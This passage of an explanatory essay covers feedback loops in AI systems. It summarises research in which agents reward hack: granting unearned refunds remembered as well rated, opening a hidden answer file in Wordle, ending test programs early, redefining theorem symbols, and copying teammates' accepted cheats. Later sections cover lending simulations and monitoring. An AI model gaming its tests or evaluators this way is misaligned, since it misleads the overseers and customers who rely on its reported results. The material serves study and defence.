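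The timing makes the single refund a plausible cause but doesn't prove that it was. A stronger test would be to remove that entry at round 50 and rerun the later rounds several times. Each checkpoint also used only ten test queries, so one changed answer moves the unsafe rate by ten percentage points. It's hard to judge how readily the simulated rater rewarded refunds, because the rater instructions printed with the experiment are from a different test, in which a customer gives high scores to a salesperson who lies about a drone.

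### The refund agent in the news

In early 2026 a similar story circulated about a real customer-service agent. Future Humanism, a website about AI, credits IBM with identifying the case. A customer talked the agent into a refund that broke company policy, then left a positive public review. The agent then approved more such refunds to get more good reviews.

Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* traces the story to a CNBC article by Barbara Booth, which reported an IBM executive's account of the case. The blogs that repeat this anecdote add no independent evidence. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* states that the behaviour ran for weeks before anyone caught it. This detail is poorly supported, because in the passage that Virtuwise relays, "weeks or months" describes how long small AI errors in general can take to grow.

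The story is believable, and Shao and colleagues had published their refund simulation the year before. But the retellings leave out how a public review reached the agent. The agent might have kept a memory of past cases, the company might have retrained it on reviews, or it might have had instructions to seek good ones. The case is a reasonable illustration of the risk, but it can't show how common the problem is or that memory was the cause.

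### What happens when the agent gets a warning about its memory

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction in the prompt. Shao and colleagues told agents that their memories were "for reference only" and that they must make their own decisions based on the current context. Across the tempting cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. The coding agent's refusal rate for malicious requests rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. The instruction is worth including, but an agent that acts unsafely in about half of the tempting cases is still not safe to let issue refunds unsupervised.

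The February 2026 risk report by Liu and colleagues, which further tested agents that expand their own memories and tools, was gloomier. It found that reward hacking persisted at "non-negligible levels" and that safety reminders gave "only superficial protection". The report isn't an independent check, because it comes from the same laboratory as the earlier paper and shares several of its authors. It also found that agents that interacted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe. Gathering experience may therefore be harmless when the experience doesn't reward a bad shortcut.

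Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, tried a separate supervisor. They worked with systems that invent their own coding or reasoning tasks, attempt them and train on the results. A second language model reviewed the tasks, the reasoning, the answers and the test results. It pointed out problems without supplying solutions, and a summary of its criticism went into the system's prompt for the next training step. The researchers then measured how often each trained model resisted misleading memories, using the reward-hacking benchmark from Shao and colleagues:

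| Starting model | Before self-training | After self-training | With a fixed safety prompt | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 53.7% | 58.5% | 56.1% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1% | 36.6% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58.5% | 53.7% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 73.2% | 65.9% | 68.3% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.1% | 29.3% | 39.0% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 73.2% |

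The supervisor beat the fixed prompt every time, and for Qwen3-8B it more than doubled resistance compared with unsupervised self-training. But three of the six models still ended up less resistant than they were before self-training. The smaller gains are also uncertain because the benchmark has about 40 cases, so each case changes the score by roughly 2.5 points.

Another reason to discount the result somewhat is that the supervisor's written rules gave "unnecessary freebies" as an example of reward hacking and used a refund to illustrate how to phrase feedback. That is close to what the benchmark tests, so the supervisor might do less well against a shortcut that nobody had described to it. The supervisor also acted while the model's weights were changing, so the experiment shows that training can make a model less susceptible to bad memories, but it doesn't test a supervisor that inspects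 the memories themselves.

Shao and colleagues also recommend testing each change to an agent before it goes live and keeping earlier versions, so that a company can restore the agent's memory from before the trouble began. They don't measure how well these steps work.

### Once a cheat has worked

Persistence is easier to see clearly in a game than in customer service, because researchers can define exactly what counts as cheating. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models access to files while they played text games. In the word-guessing game Wordle, one hidden file contained the answer, and the software recorded each time a model opened it. Each run had ten games, and the model kept the earlier ones in memory.

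Three of the five models cheated in this set-up. They often played several games before doing so, but after the first time they almost always cheated again. This may be partly because a model that has found the answer file knows that it exists. The runs in which a model cheated at all may also have been those in which it was more inclined to cheat from the start. Either way, the developer has a model that tends to keep using a shortcut for as long as it remembers it.

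In separate single-game tests, explicitly forbidding cheating made it less common in all five models but didn't eliminate it. Telling agents to treat memories as references was also only partly successful.

### How the habit reaches other agents

Many companies now run agents in teams that share code, plans and notes, so one agent's success can become an example for the rest. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied how cheating spreads in such teams. They trained small coding models by rewarding them for passing automated tests, which the models' programs could interfere with. The models learned tricks such as stopping the test program early with a signal that every test had passed. The researchers then showed the cheating models' accepted work to other models, without changing those models' weights.

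Some much stronger models copied the tricks. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 51.5% of its submissions after seeing three programs from the worst source, and in 84.9% after seeing ten. GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. But when GPT-5.5 failed a task and received the error messages, it cheated in later attempts on 14.5% to 24.9% of those tasks, so testing only first attempts would have missed most of the problem.

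Models also picked up cheating through plans and shared memory. When a cheating model wrote the plan and Llama-3.3-70B wrote the code, with both revising after feedback, Llama cheated on 40.9% of problems, compared with none when the planner was honest. In the memory experiment, a cheating agent and a second agent saved their programs and test results in a shared store, which the second agent consulted in later rounds. Copying was strongest for Qwen3-235B and Claude Opus 4.7.

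Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat will spread. Let x be the share of cheats among the accepted solutions, and let each new agent see k of those solutions. When cheats are rare, the chance of seeing one is about kx. Let θ₁ be the chance that an agent produces an accepted cheat after seeing one, and u₀ the chance that it solves the task when it has seen none. New cheats then arrive at a rate of about kxθ₁ and genuine solutions at a rate of about u₀, so

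next share of cheats ≈ (kθ₁ / u₀) · x.

The share of cheats grows if kθ₁/u₀ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Suppose each agent sees five solutions and has a 10% chance of copying a cheat. On easy tasks that agents solve 80% of the time, the factor is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.6, and cheating dies out. On hard tasks that they solve 25% of the time, the factor is 2, so the share of cheats doubles at each step. The chance of copying a cheat is the same in both cases, but hard tasks produce fewer genuine solutions to dilute the cheats.

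In the experiments, too, several chains of agents working on hard tasks kept cheating after the original cheater had left. In some chains the cheating increased, and the code comments justifying it became more numerous and more persuasive. Several coordinating models, which assigned tasks partly on the basis of past test results, also chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of it.

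These cheats began in training that was deliberately exploitable, but in a run of 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematical proofs, one agent found a cheat on its own. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* recounts how the agent discovered it could redefine the symbols in a theorem until the statement was trivially true. The agent saved this trick in its memory as a breakthrough for future runs, and a shared library automatically published every proof that the checker accepted. According to tbreak, the agents had produced 37 genuine solutions before the trick helped them clear the remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing proofs or warning others, but they could not stop the cheating.

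### Does rejecting the cheat help?

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what agents learn from the label on a colleague's work. Agents received programming problems that included one faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. A file listed what teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. These results come from separate experiments, so the comparison is only approximate:

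| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed | 68% |
| A cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. A rejected cheat still shows agents that read it code that passes the test, so a team that rejects bad work also needs to keep it out of the material other agents read.

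Warnings worked better when they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest agent reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents cheated even after a warning.

In Vaid's experiments, 72 of 84 agents copied a cheat presented as their own earlier attempt, compared with 84 of 84 when it came from a teammate. The habit also carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, hardly above 32%. Written notes may lose the details that make a cheat easy to repeat, whereas the memory in the refund simulation kept the actions and their scores. Nobody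 has yet compared the two kinds of memory on the same task.

The rates in these experiments are probably higher than in ordinary work, because no honest solution could pass the faulty test. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Its predecessor, Opus 4.7, was among the worst models in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, while GPT-5.5 was among the best. Several other OpenAI models readily copied the cheat in Vaid's experiments, so a good result in one set-up does not reliably predict a good result in another.

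### When the agent also changes its evaluator

In all these experiments, the rules for judging success stayed the same while the agents changed. Some newer systems also revise those rules. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Their main distinction is between systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator and systems that also alter the standard of improvement. Nearly all the papers concern the first kind.

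Suppose the refund agent's company lets it update its automatic judge from past conversations that earned high ratings. Many of those conversations now contain refunds, so the new judge learns that good service includes a quick refund. The judge then approves more refunds, and these supply examples for its next update. The company might see its quality score rise from 80% to 90%. To find out what had happened, it could have both judges score saved conversations from both versions of the agent:

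| | Original judge | Revised judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 80% | 93% |
| Revised agent | 70% | 90% |

In this invented example, the agent got worse by either judge's standard. The reported improvement came entirely from changing judges, and nobody could have seen this from the two numbers on the dashboard.

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, recommend this kind of rescoring. They define the change in risk from one version to the next as

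Δr = r(Sₜ₊₁; J\*, E\*) − r(Sₜ; J\*, E\*),

where S is the system, J\* a fixed judge and E\* a fixed set of test conditions. Holding the last two constant means that a difference in the result must come from the system, apart from random variation. They also advise keeping rejected updates, so that developers can check whether the selection process favours risky ones. If two proposed updates have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, and the system always picks the second, selection has raised the risk by ten points above the average proposal.

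A fixed judge can still be wrong. Vaid's faulty test never changed, and neither did the preference for high satisfaction scores in the 40 memory cases. A fixed judge that misses unearned refunds will keep missing them. It may also miss new kinds of failure, so Gong and colleagues suggest adding tests over time while keeping the old ones for comparison. Their paper is a framework with no experiments, but Hu and colleagues tested one part of the idea by having separate models approve or reject code. These reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some genuine solutions. Most of them let more cheats through when they could see that the code had passed the original tests.

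A useful outside judge for the refund agent would compare each refund with the company's policy without seeing the customer's rating. The agent shouldn't be able to edit that judge or approve its own changes to it. A different model isn't necessarily an independent judge, because two models trained on similar data may both wrongly infer from a customer's satisfaction that the decision was correct.

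## How can developers find such a loop before release?

Developers can start looking for a self-confirming loop before a system has any users, because most of the routes by which its outputs could return are already visible in the design. The first step is to draw them. She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*, give a template with five parts: the model, whoever acts on its predictions, the outside world, the way each decision changes that world, and the part of the world that reaches the system as data. A developer can then work through four steps:

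1. List every output and every action that someone takes because of it.
2. Follow each action until it reaches something the system will use later: an input, a training label, a reward or a stored memory. Include routes through other organisations and through people who leave.
3. For each path, write down whom it affects, what the success score would show if it harmed them, and how long the harm would take to appear.
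4. Begin with the paths where harm would leave the score unchanged or raise it. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems* adds a useful question here, which is what intervention would break the cycle.

*Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (Creager, Madras and colleagues, 2019) recommends causal diagrams for this kind of problem, with arrows running from causes to effects. These diagrams can't contain circles, so a loop has to be drawn as a chain over time. For example, January's credit score affects January's decision, which affects February's credit score. To draw the chain, the developer has to specify how long each cause takes to have its effect.

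### A loan model that learns only from people it approved

Suppose a lender's success score is the share of its approved loans that borrowers repay. Its map might include these paths:

| Path back to the system | Who could be harmed | What the score would show | When the harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: only approved applicants produce repayment records | Creditworthy people the lender rejects | Nothing | At once for them, never in the lender's records |
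| Input: a default lowers the borrower's credit score | People who couldn't afford the loan | A fall | Months or years |
| Input: rejected applicants try other lenders, whose credit checks lower their scores | Rejected applicants | Nothing | Weeks |
| Reward: a stricter cut-off raises the repayment rate, so the team tightens it again | People just below the cut-off | A rise | Months |
| Memory: the applicant's file lists earlier rejections | People the lender once rejected by mistake | Nothing | At the next application |
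| Participation: a group that expects rejection stops applying | Its creditworthy members | Nothing | Years |

Only the default path would lower the score. The missing labels deserve attention first because every later version of the model will inherit them.

In an invented example, the lender has 600 salaried applicants, 90% of whom would repay, and 400 freelancers, 88% of whom would. It earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $500 on a default, so a loan is profitable on average when the chance of repayment is above 83.3%. But the lender's old records come from a recession and show a 70% repayment rate for freelancers, so the model rejects them all.

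| | Lend to salaried applicants only | Lend to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 600 | 1,000 |
| Repaid | 540 (90%) | 892 (89.2%) |
| Profit | $24,000 | $35,200 |

Correcting the mistake would raise profit by nearly half, but the success score would fall by 0.8 points. Retraining can't help, because the data never includes repayments by freelancers.

The usual check, testing the model on records set aside for that purpose, fails for the same reason. Srinivasan (2020) points out in *ML-fairness-gym* that such a test set may contain repayment information only for people who received loans. The lender would have to look for older loans made under looser rules, or lend to a random sample of freelancers. If it lent to 50, about 44 would repay, whereas the model predicts 35. If the model were right, the experiment would cost about $4,000, and 15 people would have a default on their records.

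### Simulating many rounds

A developer can use a simulation to study what a map doesn't show, such as how strong each path is and what happens when several operate together. The developer builds a simple artificial population, lets the system make decisions about it, updates the population to reflect those decisions, and repeats.

*Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), by D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, simulates 100 rounds of bank lending, extending earlier work by Liu and co-authors on the effects of a single round. Two groups of applicants start with different credit scores. In each round, the bank applies a cut-off, and the simulation randomly decides whether each borrower repays. The borrower's score rises after repayment and falls after default. One version of the bank maximises profit, and another must also satisfy *equality of opportunity*, meaning it approves the same share of creditworthy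 applicants in both groups.

According to Srinivasan, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the disadvantaged group, which led to more defaults and a wider gap in credit scores than under the profit-maximising bank. The group also received many more loans, so whether it was worse off depends on whether the extra loans matter more than the defaults and the wider gap.

The other finding was that a bank can be equally fair in every round and unequal overall. This is a case of Simpson's paradox, as some invented figures for approvals of creditworthy applicants show:

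| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 68 of 120 (57%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |

A real bank couldn't fill in this table because it never learns which rejected applicants would have repaid. A developer who simulates the lending knows this, which is a major reason to use a simulation.

Developers may not know the right numbers to put into a simulation, such as how far a default lowers a credit score, so She et al. treat uncertain numbers as settings to vary. Their program runs each combination it tests many times with different random events, records how much unfairness grows from its starting level, and uses regression to work out which settings affect that growth. Developers don't have to run every combination. Ten yes-or-no settings have 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones include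 every possible pair of values for any two settings.

In the lending case, She and colleagues ran 768 combinations of settings and measured unfairness as the gap in approval rates. The bank's decision rule explained about 77% of the variation in how much unfairness grew, while the size of the credit-score drop after a default explained about 1.4%. The profit-maximising rule did better than the equal-opportunity one. A team with limited time should therefore focus on the decision rule, at least if the real credit-score drop lies within the range tested. In a policing simulation, the setting that mattered most was how much crime officers discovered outside the predicted hot spots. Average unfairness in that simulation rose from 0.7% to 21.5%, so a check on the first day would have found almost none.

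Both of these lending simulations leave out people who give up on applying. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, include them, using an artificial population of 12,000 men and 12,000 women based on US income data. A group's rate of applying at time t is

λ(t) = f(μ) + 0.3 Σ e^(−2(t − t_j)),

where μ is the group's average wealth and the t_j are the times of its past approvals. As in PredPol's crime forecast, each past event, here an approval, gives the rate a boost that then fades.

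A lender trained for equality of opportunity soon met its target, and the gap in approval rates fell to 0.01. But men started wealthier and applied more, and by the end they had filed four times as many applications as women. In one version, the share of women receiving a loan in each period peaked at around 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Between 15% and 26% of each sex never got a loan. The approval rates did not reflect this because they counted only people who still applied.

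Palit and colleagues got a much better result when they penalised the wealth gap instead. Nearly everyone received a loan at some point, and the final wealth gap shrank from about 1,087 to 47, although profit fell by about a third. They recommend this rule over all the others they tested.

That recommendation depends heavily on Eutopia's assumption that defaulting leaves a borrower no poorer, which means generous lending can't hurt borrowers. In the simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, a default lowers the borrower's credit score, and generous lending did hurt some borrowers. This difference probably helps explain why the profit-maximising bank looks relatively good in the older simulations and bad in Eutopia. A lender should run simulations under both assumptions before choosing a rule. It may also want to vary the reasons people leave. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population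 Dynamics* describes a loan simulator with a social network, in which applicants can opt out if they perceive the bank as unfair.

### A mathematical test for hidden loops

Simulators like these need a theory of how borrowers behave. Anton Khritankov and co-authors have worked on a more general warning sign, a change in the spread of a model's errors over repeated retraining.

Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect*, write f_t for the probability distribution of the data in round t. One round of the system turns it into the next distribution:

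f_(t+1) = D_t(f_t).

D_t covers everything that happens in between: drawing a sample, training the model, making predictions, and mixing some of those predictions back into the data. To see where this leads, the researchers follow the distribution of the errors, meaning recorded outcomes minus predictions. In the simplest case,

f_t(x) = ψ_t · f_0(ψ_t · x),

so the curve of errors keeps its shape while its width is divided by ψ_t. If a house-price model starts with a typical error of $20,000 and ψ_t reaches 4, the typical error is $5,000.

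They prove that if ψ_t grows without limit, the errors shrink to zero, which they call a positive feedback loop. If ψ_t falls to zero, the errors spread out without limit, and the system amplifies its own mistakes. If ψ_t settles at some other value, the spread stops changing.

In such a loop, shrinking errors can mean that the model's predictions have started to influence the recorded outcomes, rather than that the model has improved. If sellers ask the price the model suggests and buyers accept it, sale prices will closely match the predictions, whatever the houses would have sold for otherwise.

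The experiments used 2,000 artificial records and linear models. At each step, the researchers replaced an old record with a new one. The new record's outcome was either the true value or a random number centred on the model's prediction. Below, "scatter" means the variance of that random number relative to the model's squared error.

| Chance of using the prediction | Scatter around it | Spread of errors over time |
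|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | Shrinks towards zero |
| 10% | 0.9 | Stays about the same |
| 100% | 3 | Grows |

The theory also provides a test of whether a short run can predict a long one. If the system follows the same rule in every round, the logarithm of the error curve's height at zero should follow a straight line across rounds. The line was nearly straight in some set-ups but bent in others.

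Before release, a developer could run the same exercise on a real training set, feeding back more and more of the model's predictions to see when the errors begin to collapse. Smaller errors wouldn't be enough to show a loop, because a model that is really improving also makes them. The developer could tell the two apart by checking the model's predictions against outcomes it never influenced.

The test would miss the freelancers. The lender's repayment records are genuine, and 90% of its salaried borrowers repay in every round, so the spread of errors never changes. The test works better for systems whose predictions influence the recorded outcomes, such as price forecasts, than for systems that determine whose outcomes are recorded.

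### Why a short A/B test can favour the harmful version

An A/B test, which compares two randomly chosen groups, is usually better evidence than replaying old data. *Fair ranking* (2022), a review of ranking systems, notes that offline experiments on recommenders don't always predict what happens in A/B tests or long simulations. But if the lender tests a new model, B, against its current model, A, for four weeks, several things could make B look better while it does more harm.

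The test may be too short to reveal harm. If a loan counts as a default after 90 days without payment, a four-week test of two versions of a lending system will end before any new loan can default. A version that lends people more than they can afford will look as if it brings in more business.

Even a year-long test can miss harm if the lender looks only at averages. Like the chatbot that harmed only its gameable users, B could raise the default rate among 2% of borrowers from 10% to 30%, while a small improvement for everyone else lowered the overall rate from 5.1% to 5.0%. Separate results for each group would reveal the harm if the lender had recorded whatever distinguishes those 2%.

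The two groups can also affect each other. If the lender has money for 1,000 loans a month and B approves people faster, B might make 600 loans and leave 400 for A. B then seems to lend 50% more, although switching everyone to B would still produce 1,000 loans. Sharing data can also hide harm, because if both versions retrain on pooled records, A learns B's mistakes and the difference between them shrinks. Assigning whole towns to one version, with separate budgets and records, reduces both problems but requires a much bigger test to get a clear answer.

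Finally, a test may judge versions by the same number that the loop distorts. A version that rejects every freelancer scores 90%, while one that accepts them scores 89.2%, so a larger sample would only make the lender more confident in the wrong choice. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o, which counted thumbs-up ratings, had this weakness.

The last column of the path map gives the minimum length of the test, and the third column shows for which paths the test needs to measure an outcome other than the success score. When the harm takes years to appear, no company will delay its launch that long, which is one reason to keep a holdout group after release.

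### Writing the expectations down

All of this work produces assumptions that someone should be able to check later. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes recording them in a document called a Reward Report, building on the white paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022). A Reward Report records what the system optimises and why, and its developers revise it as they learn what the system does in use, whereas the better-known model card describes a model's performance at one point in time.

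It has six sections: basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the people and institutions involved, the technical implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. The most useful entries for finding self-confirming loops are these, filled in here for the imaginary lender:

- **Performance metrics**, which are part of the reward: repayment rate and profit.
- **Oversight metrics**, which aren't part of the reward but still need watching, with the reason for leaving them out: the share of freelancers who get a loan.
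- **Known failure modes**: the model never learns about people it rejects.
- **Update triggers**, which oblige the team to reopen the report: applications from any group fall by 20% in a year.
- **Changelog**: what the team changed, when, and what it had observed.

A trigger can also be a group of people with the power to demand an audit. Wahi recommends deciding in advance what will happen if independent evidence contradicts the score. That seems wise, since a team that has just had its best quarter would find it hard to decide fairly.

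Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report on BlenderBot 3, a Meta chatbot released in August 2022 and designed to improve through users' feedback. They corresponded with its designers, and the exercise raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would lead Meta to take the chatbot offline. They also wrote reports on a game-playing system, a film recommender and a traffic-control project.

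No developer outside the Reward Reports project appears to have published such a report. The project's website names no companies that use the format and says many questions remain about where it applies. Hugging Face's *Deep RL Course documentation* teaches the format, but Lambert, who helped invent it, worked at Hugging Face. More generally, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) finds that companies rarely update their documentation when they make major changes to a model.

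Gilbert has also criticized the format. In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) say that Reward Reports fall short of tracking a system's performance on key metrics over time, and suggest adding users' comments and standard test results. They are harsher about the official alternatives, including Canada's questionnaire for government algorithms. It asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes are very high, and may work mainly as a rubber stamp. A Reward Report could easily become a rubber stamp too if nobody outside the team reads it.

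### How people adapt once a system is in wide use

Some feedback paths don't exist until many people use the system. Gilbert and colleagues call these *exogenous feedback*, meaning that the surrounding world changes in ways the designers left out of the specification. In their example, suburban roads in Los Gatos, California, became congested when routing apps sent drivers along them as a shortcut. A trial with fifty drivers would probably have missed this problem because the roads would have stayed quiet.

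People also learn what the system rewards. Fybish and Susnjak add that, in the hospital readmission example, a patient who wants the follow-up care might exaggerate their symptoms at the discharge interview. Patients in a pilot study have little reason to do this because nobody has yet worked out what the model responds to. Loan applicants may likewise need a year or two, and advice from each other, to learn which answers get a loan approved.

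Developers can't rely on past data to find such a loop. Palit and colleagues point out that a standard credit dataset comes from one fixed rule for accepting applicants, so it doesn't show how people would respond to a different one. An experiment could show this, but to measure long-term harm, the lender would have to subject real people to rules it expects to fail.

How people adapt in a simulation is always somebody's guess. In Eutopia, the researchers chose the 0.3 in the formula for applications and gave both sexes the same value so that any difference between them would come from the lender's decisions. A developer can also try 0.1 and 0.6. If women stop applying at all three values, the lending rule needs changing before launch. If they stop only at 0.6, the real value is one of the first things to measure once the system is in use.

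## What should be monitored after release?

Suppose a lender's default rate rises from 5% to 6% in the year after it launches a new model. The model has helped if a recession would have pushed the rate to 7% without it, but has done harm if the rate would have stayed at 5%. The lender's records look the same in both cases, because each applicant got one decision and nobody can see what a different decision would have led to.

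Monitoring therefore requires a way to supply this missing comparison. A team can estimate it from cases where people made different decisions, or create it by excluding some randomly chosen cases from the system.

### Checking a forecast that people act on

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) applies the estimation approach to a hospital model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. The model makes two forecasts for each patient, one with an early follow-up appointment and one without. The clinician sees both forecasts and decides whether to book the appointment, so the hospital learns only whether the forecast for the chosen option was right.

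The hospital approved the model based on its positive predictive value (PPV) and negative predictive value (NPV). PPV is the share of patients who return to hospital among those the model predicted would return. NPV is the share who stay out of hospital among those it predicted would stay out.

It would be natural to calculate NPV from the patients who went home without follow-up, but clinicians don't choose those patients at random. In this invented example, the model expects 200 patients to stay out of hospital without follow-up:

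| | Lowest-risk patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Would return without follow-up | 10 | 30 |
| Actually go home without follow-up | 90 | 30 |
| Return, among those who went home without it | 9 | 9 |

The true NPV is 160 out of 200, or 80%. The hospital's records show 102 out of 120, or 85%, because clinicians booked follow-up for most of the riskier patients.

To correct this, the hospital can weight each patient by one over the probability of the treatment they received, as in the repair for police patrols. The returning patients then count as 9/0.9 + 9/0.3 = 40 out of 200, which leaves the correct 80%.

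If the model deteriorates and 40 of the riskier patients would return instead of 30, the true NPV falls to 75%, but the NPV calculated from the unweighted records is 82.5%. A hospital that had set its alarm at 78% would get no warning.

### How the control chart works

Feng and colleagues track these measures with a CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, a tool from industrial quality control. If the minimum acceptable NPV is 80%, each patient's forecast subtracts 0.2 from a running total if it is correct and adds 0.8 if it is wrong. At an NPV of 80%, these changes cancel out on average. At 70%, the total rises by an average of 0.7 × (−0.2) + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.1 per patient, or about 10 for every 100 patients.

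In symbols, the chart plots

C(t) = max over τ of Σ (c − correct_i), summed from patient τ to patient t,

where c is the minimum and correct_i is 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. Taking the maximum over every possible starting point τ means that two good years can't cancel out a bad month. The weighted version divides correct_i by the probability of the treatment the patient got, and sets it to zero if the patient got the other treatment.

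The hospital investigates when C(t) crosses a control limit. A lower limit catches problems sooner but causes more false alarms. Feng and colleagues set theirs to allow a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

### Three criteria and six procedures

The hospital also has to decide what counts as a failure. Feng and colleagues compare three criteria, from the least strict to the strictest:

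- Average accuracy: PPV and NPV must stay above set minimums. This is easy to interpret, but a decline in one group of patients can hide behind an improvement in another.
- Subgroup accuracy: each named group of patients has its own minimums. The hospital needs more data at the start to set them, and must allow for the extra false alarms that come from running many tests.
- Overconfidence: for every type of patient, the forecast must not be more extreme than the true risk by more than a tolerance δ. With forecast f and true risk p, the rule is s(f − p) ≤ δ, where s is +1 for forecasts above 50% and −1 for those below. A forecast of 90% breaks the rule if the true risk is 75%. A forecast of 60% doesn't, because it errs on the side of caution.

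Each criterion can use observational data, where clinicians choose the treatment, or interventional data, where the hospital assigns it at random with known probabilities. That makes six procedures, which rely on up to two assumptions.

*Positivity* means that every type of patient has some chance of getting each treatment. A good model can undermine this, because clinicians may follow it so closely that some types of patient never get the other option. *Conditional exchangeability* means that, once the analyst has accounted for everything on record, the choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patient would do. This fails if a clinician books a follow-up because a patient looks frail but doesn't record the frailty. The hospital can't test for such failures with its own data.

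| Criterion | Who chooses treatment | Assumptions | Detection speed in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | Chance | Positivity | Slower, though randomising sometimes helped |
| Average accuracy | Clinicians | Positivity, exchangeability | Slower |
| Subgroup accuracy | Chance | Positivity | Slower, though randomising sometimes helped |
| Subgroup accuracy | Clinicians | Positivity, exchangeability | Slower |
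| Overconfidence | Chance | Neither | Fastest |
| Overconfidence | Clinicians | Exchangeability | About as fast as with randomised treatment |

Measuring average or subgroup accuracy also requires a preliminary study of how clinicians choose treatments, unless the hospital assigns treatments at random. The overconfidence criterion doesn't require this study, because it compares each forecast directly with the outcome under the treatment the patient got.

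The simulations changed patients' true risks after the 500th patient. The researchers varied the size of the change (10 or 20 points), which treatment it affected, and whether it affected everyone, a group the charts tracked or a group they didn't. Monitoring overconfidence was consistently the most powerful of the corrected methods, especially when the change was small or affected few patients. Whether monitoring average accuracy was more powerful than monitoring subgroup accuracy depended on how many patients the change affected and whether they belonged to a tracked group.

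Uncorrected monitoring raised the alarm first when everyone's risk changed, partly because positive predictive value (PPV) had already dropped when clinicians began acting on the forecasts. In other set-ups, it was among the slowest methods.

Randomising treatment sped up detection when the forecasts for patients with follow-up went wrong, but slowed it when the forecasts for patients without follow-up went wrong. When clinicians chose the treatment, they sent most patients home without follow-up, so randomising left fewer of these patients to learn from.

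Feng and colleagues conclude that monitoring overconfidence with ordinary clinical data is a reasonable choice for this hospital, although the model might need recalibrating first. The simulations probably overstate how well this method works, because every simulated change moved the true risks towards 50% and so made the forecasts overconfident. But the researchers set the control limits in a way that made the other two criteria more sensitive than usual, and those criteria still performed worse.

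All six procedures check whether forecasts are right, not whether patients benefit. Suppose the radiotherapy model had forecast that 50% of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. Both forecasts would have been correct, so none of these charts would have raised an alarm while the hospital withheld radiotherapy and 20 more patients died. AUC rose in that example, so it would not have revealed the harm either. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that measuring a system's overall effect on patients requires a different kind of randomisation.

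### Holdout groups and how large they must be

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of people or cases to which the system, or an update to it, is not applied. If the lender had one, the holdout group and the other borrowers would go through the same recession, so any difference in their default rates beyond chance would come from the model.

A holdout can reveal a feedback loop only if the same people stay in it long enough for the loop to develop. It's best to recruit them when they sign up, before the system has influenced them. X's feed, for example, influenced whom people followed. As in an A/B test, the holdout's records also need to stay separate from those of people exposed to the system.

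The number of people needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates of the bad outcome. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For a rise from 10% to 12%, this is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.0004, or about 3,800 people per group.

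Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of users needed, so small effects on the average require enormous groups. Suppose a harmful outcome becomes more common, rising from 10% to 20%, but only among 2% of users. The overall average moves by 0.2 points, and detecting that takes about 356,000 people per group. If the company examines the 2% separately, it needs only about 200 of them per group, which it would find among roughly 10,000 users per group.

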